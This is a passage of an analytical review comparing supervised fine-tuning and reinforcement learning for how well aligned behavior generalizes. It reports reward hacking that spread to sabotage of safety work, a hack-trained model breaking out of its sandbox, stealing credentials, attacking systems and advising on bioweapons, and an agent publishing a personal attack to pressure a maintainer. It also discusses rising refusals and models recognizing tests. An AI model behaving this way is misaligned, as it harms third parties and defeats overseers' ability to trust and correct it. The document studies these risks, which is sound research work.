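The health-only result is the best evidence for the hopeful argument. Training on conversations about health made the model less likely to cheat on programming tasks and less deceptive in its written reasoning. Another model, trained on the multi-domain conversations with a reward for general helpfulness, did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, so the choice of reward caused the improvement.

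Part of the change was greater caution. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Even among questions that neither model refused, the trained model did better on 19 of 20 tests. The average gain was 3.6 points on the 16 tests that used data from real users, compared with 9.1 overall. Either the benefit is smaller in ordinary use or the baseline had less room to improve there.

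A large improvement can still leave a model unreliable. On one test of cheating at impossible programming tasks, where 1 is the best score, training only on medical conversations raised the score from 0.136 to 0.400. That is a striking amount of transfer, but the model still needs supervision on such tasks.

The trained model also changed less when the researchers tried to make it misaligned. After further training on bad medical advice, its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had no RL training. Jagadeesh and colleagues note that any long RL run might have had this effect, since the comparison model had none.

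These experiments show that RL can teach aligned behavior that transfers, but not that it does so better than SFT, because none of them included SFT on good answers to the same conversations. In the closest comparison, Kutasov and colleagues described the two methods as having similar effects on their prompts.

### How deployment differs from the tests

Most comparisons of SFT and RL test models on tasks with a different subject, wording, difficulty or environment, for example by renaming commands or changing card values. Deployment can change all of these, and it also gives a model chances to do harm that the tests didn't include. Lynch and colleagues cite a real case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a programming library, rejected an autonomous agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a reversal.

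Aligned behavior in chat can fail to transfer to agent tasks. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. As Jagadeesh and colleagues summarize it, the model first learned facts about reward hacks, then went through RL in environments where such hacks worked. Around the time it began to exploit them, it also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety work. Anthropic then applied RLHF with chat-style prompts, which restored good behavior in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

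Anthropic researchers repeated the idea on a larger scale in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). They used RL to train a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. The starting checkpoint never carried out unauthorized attacks. The trained model also advised on building bioweapons when this would satisfy a grader. But it appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or no harmful way to earn a high score, and ordinary behavioral tests showed few signs of misalignment. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage, so the misbehavior was more closely tied to reward than in the 2025 study.

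Jan Betley offers an explanation in *RL creates split personas*, a 2026 essay without new experiments. When an environment rewards cheating, training pushes the model both towards cheating in general and towards cheating in situations like that one. Other environments punish and cancel the general tendency but leave much of the specific one in place. The model then behaves well in most contexts and badly in a few, much like Alice, although nobody designed it that way. If Betley is right, more alignment training might never produce a reliably aligned model as long as some RL environments keep rewarding misbehavior.

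The same process could distort a model's beliefs about whether it is in a simulation. Betley cites an incident, reported by Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a software package on the real internet would be an attack, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation and continued. A model that never loses reward by treating real systems as simulated has an incentive to make this mistake.

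Betley compares this account with another, in which a single persona tries to work out what the grader wants. TheLLM-grader account draws on *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which found that models followed a grader's preferences more as RL went on. Betley thinks both accounts may be correct for different kinds of misbehavior. On either account, good behavior in training depends on a condition that may not hold in deployment.

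Good test results are harder to interpret if a model can recognize tests. This was a problem when OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to avoid covert actions. Using data from real users, as Jagadeesh and colleagues did for some of their tests, reduces the problem.

Developers could also keep retraining on recent tasks from deployment, but the model would always face tasks newer than those it was trained on. Barzdukas and colleagues illustrated this problem with three policies that answer questions labeled with years up to 2024, 2025 and 2026, respectively, and refuse later ones. RL on questions labeled 2025 moved the model mostly to the second policy, and RL on questions labeled 2026 moved it almost entirely to the third. Accuracy on 2027 questions necessarily stayed at zero throughout, since none of the three policies answers them, but the example shows how a model could pass every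 test made from past tasks and still fail on new ones.

### Whether capabilities or alignment generalize further

AI safety researchers have long disagreed about whether models learn aligned behavior as they learn abilities. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, rejected this idea in 2022, arguing in *A central AI alignment problem* that capabilities generalize further than alignment, for reasons that would apply to any training method.

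Soares expects some future system to generalize well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without training in each. He argues that many tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking and good planning because the same logic underlies them all, and he compares this to a well that pulls systems in from many directions. But a system can think well in pursuit of almost any objective, and nothing comparable pulls the objective towards what its designers wanted. A capable system would also recognize that shutdown and other restrictions interfere with most objectives, so those restrictions would become harder to maintain as its competence grew. Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for the point at which capabilities improve suddenly and alignment does not keep up.

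His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who passed on their genes, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which helped them do so at the time. When humans came to understand reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, but invented condoms and kept enjoying food and sex. Their abilities, meanwhile, extended to moon landings, although their ancestors had never been selected for rocket engineering. Langosco and colleagues use the same comparison to make the narrower point that a difficult goal usually has simpler proxies.

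*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at the AI company Goodfire, adds a reason why aligned behavior might not transfer even when task performance does. Suppose flawed training data teach a model that problems with logarithms usually have answers beginning with 2. Eventually its code fails or its simulated bridge behaves wrongly, and the model can trace the error and correct it. But if training meant to teach kindness also teaches the model to make people dependent on it, no failed calculation reveals the mistake. If the model examines its own desires, it judges them by the values it already has. The essay sees the same asymmetry in humans, who try to calm the adrenaline that spoils a mathematics test but don't try to bring their desires back into line with reproduction.

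Beren Millidge defends the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). His starting point is a remark in a paper on RLHF that reward models usually generalize better than policies. He gives five reasons to think that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about:

- A reward model is often just a small layer on top of a language model, and it works well without much training effort. Language models also judge ethical questions about as well as people do.
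- A judge that is unsure can assume the worst and usually do no harm, whereas an agent has to handle uncertainty precisely to get anything done.
- Checking is often easier than producing, as with mathematical proofs.
- People's problems mostly come from not knowing what they want or being unable to get it. They seldom come from mistaking a bad situation for a good one.
- Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can bring it about.

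Soares bases his analogy on evolution, while Millidge bases his on how individual people behave and develop. The choice matters because people constantly explain things to children and correct them, and natural selection has no equivalent. In a comment on Soares's post, one reader asks whether raising a child might also count as an example of developing intelligence, and says the evolutionary analogy means little without a study of where it fails. Another commenter notes that evolution selects behavior directly, while some AI systems learn a model of the world, a reward function and a plan separately. That commenter expects this separation to help alignment generalize, but not nearly enough to solve the problem.

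Soares and Millidge disagree less than their slogans suggest. Soares accepts that language models can answer moral questions as well as any others, but says he doesn't count this as evidence against his view. Millidge accepts that a policy trained directly against a reward model could find and exploit its errors, and he doesn't fully understand how to instill values in the part of a system that acts without explicit planning. They still disagree about whether a system that understands human values will act on them. A later review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, reconciles the positions partly by how much supervision each assumes. Good judgment helps most while someone uses it to supervise the system, but the system's aims matter more once it works on its own. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

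### What the comparison of SFT and RL adds

The summarization experiments by Kirk and colleagues give some support to Millidge's claim about judging, because the reward model performed well on news articles. But the policy trained against it was not similarly robust, so a reward model that generalizes well doesn't automatically produce a policy that does.

AlphaAlign's results suggest that even a base model can recognize harmful requests. Such results make it less plausible that current models fail because they can't recognize bad behavior. But they don't test Soares's prediction, which is about systems far more capable than any in these experiments. He warned in advance that good results from weaker systems would create false confidence.

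The comparison gives Soares's side examples from both SFT and RL in which skill survives but the intended aim does not. It doesn't show that this is the usual outcome, because in the clearest cases the researchers chose training data that fit the aim and its proxy equally well. The results for health-only training are evidence against Soares's side, at least for present models and moderate shifts.

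RL finds and reinforces whatever scores well, including strategies that the developers never thought of. SFT on carefully checked answers largely avoids this risk because it teaches the behavior in its examples, which developers can read before training. The hacking model learned its methods through RL, and its skill at pursuing reward then transferred to new systems. If RL does generalize better, a mistake in the reward may also affect behavior in more situations.

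Most published comparisons report a single score that combines a model's ability with its aim, so they can't separate the two. Lin and colleagues' comparison, which used fake environments, was an exception. A comparable test for alignment would train the same good behavior with reinforcement learning and with supervised fine-tuning, change the conditions, and measure separately whether the model could still do the task and whether it still stayed within the limits on how to do it.
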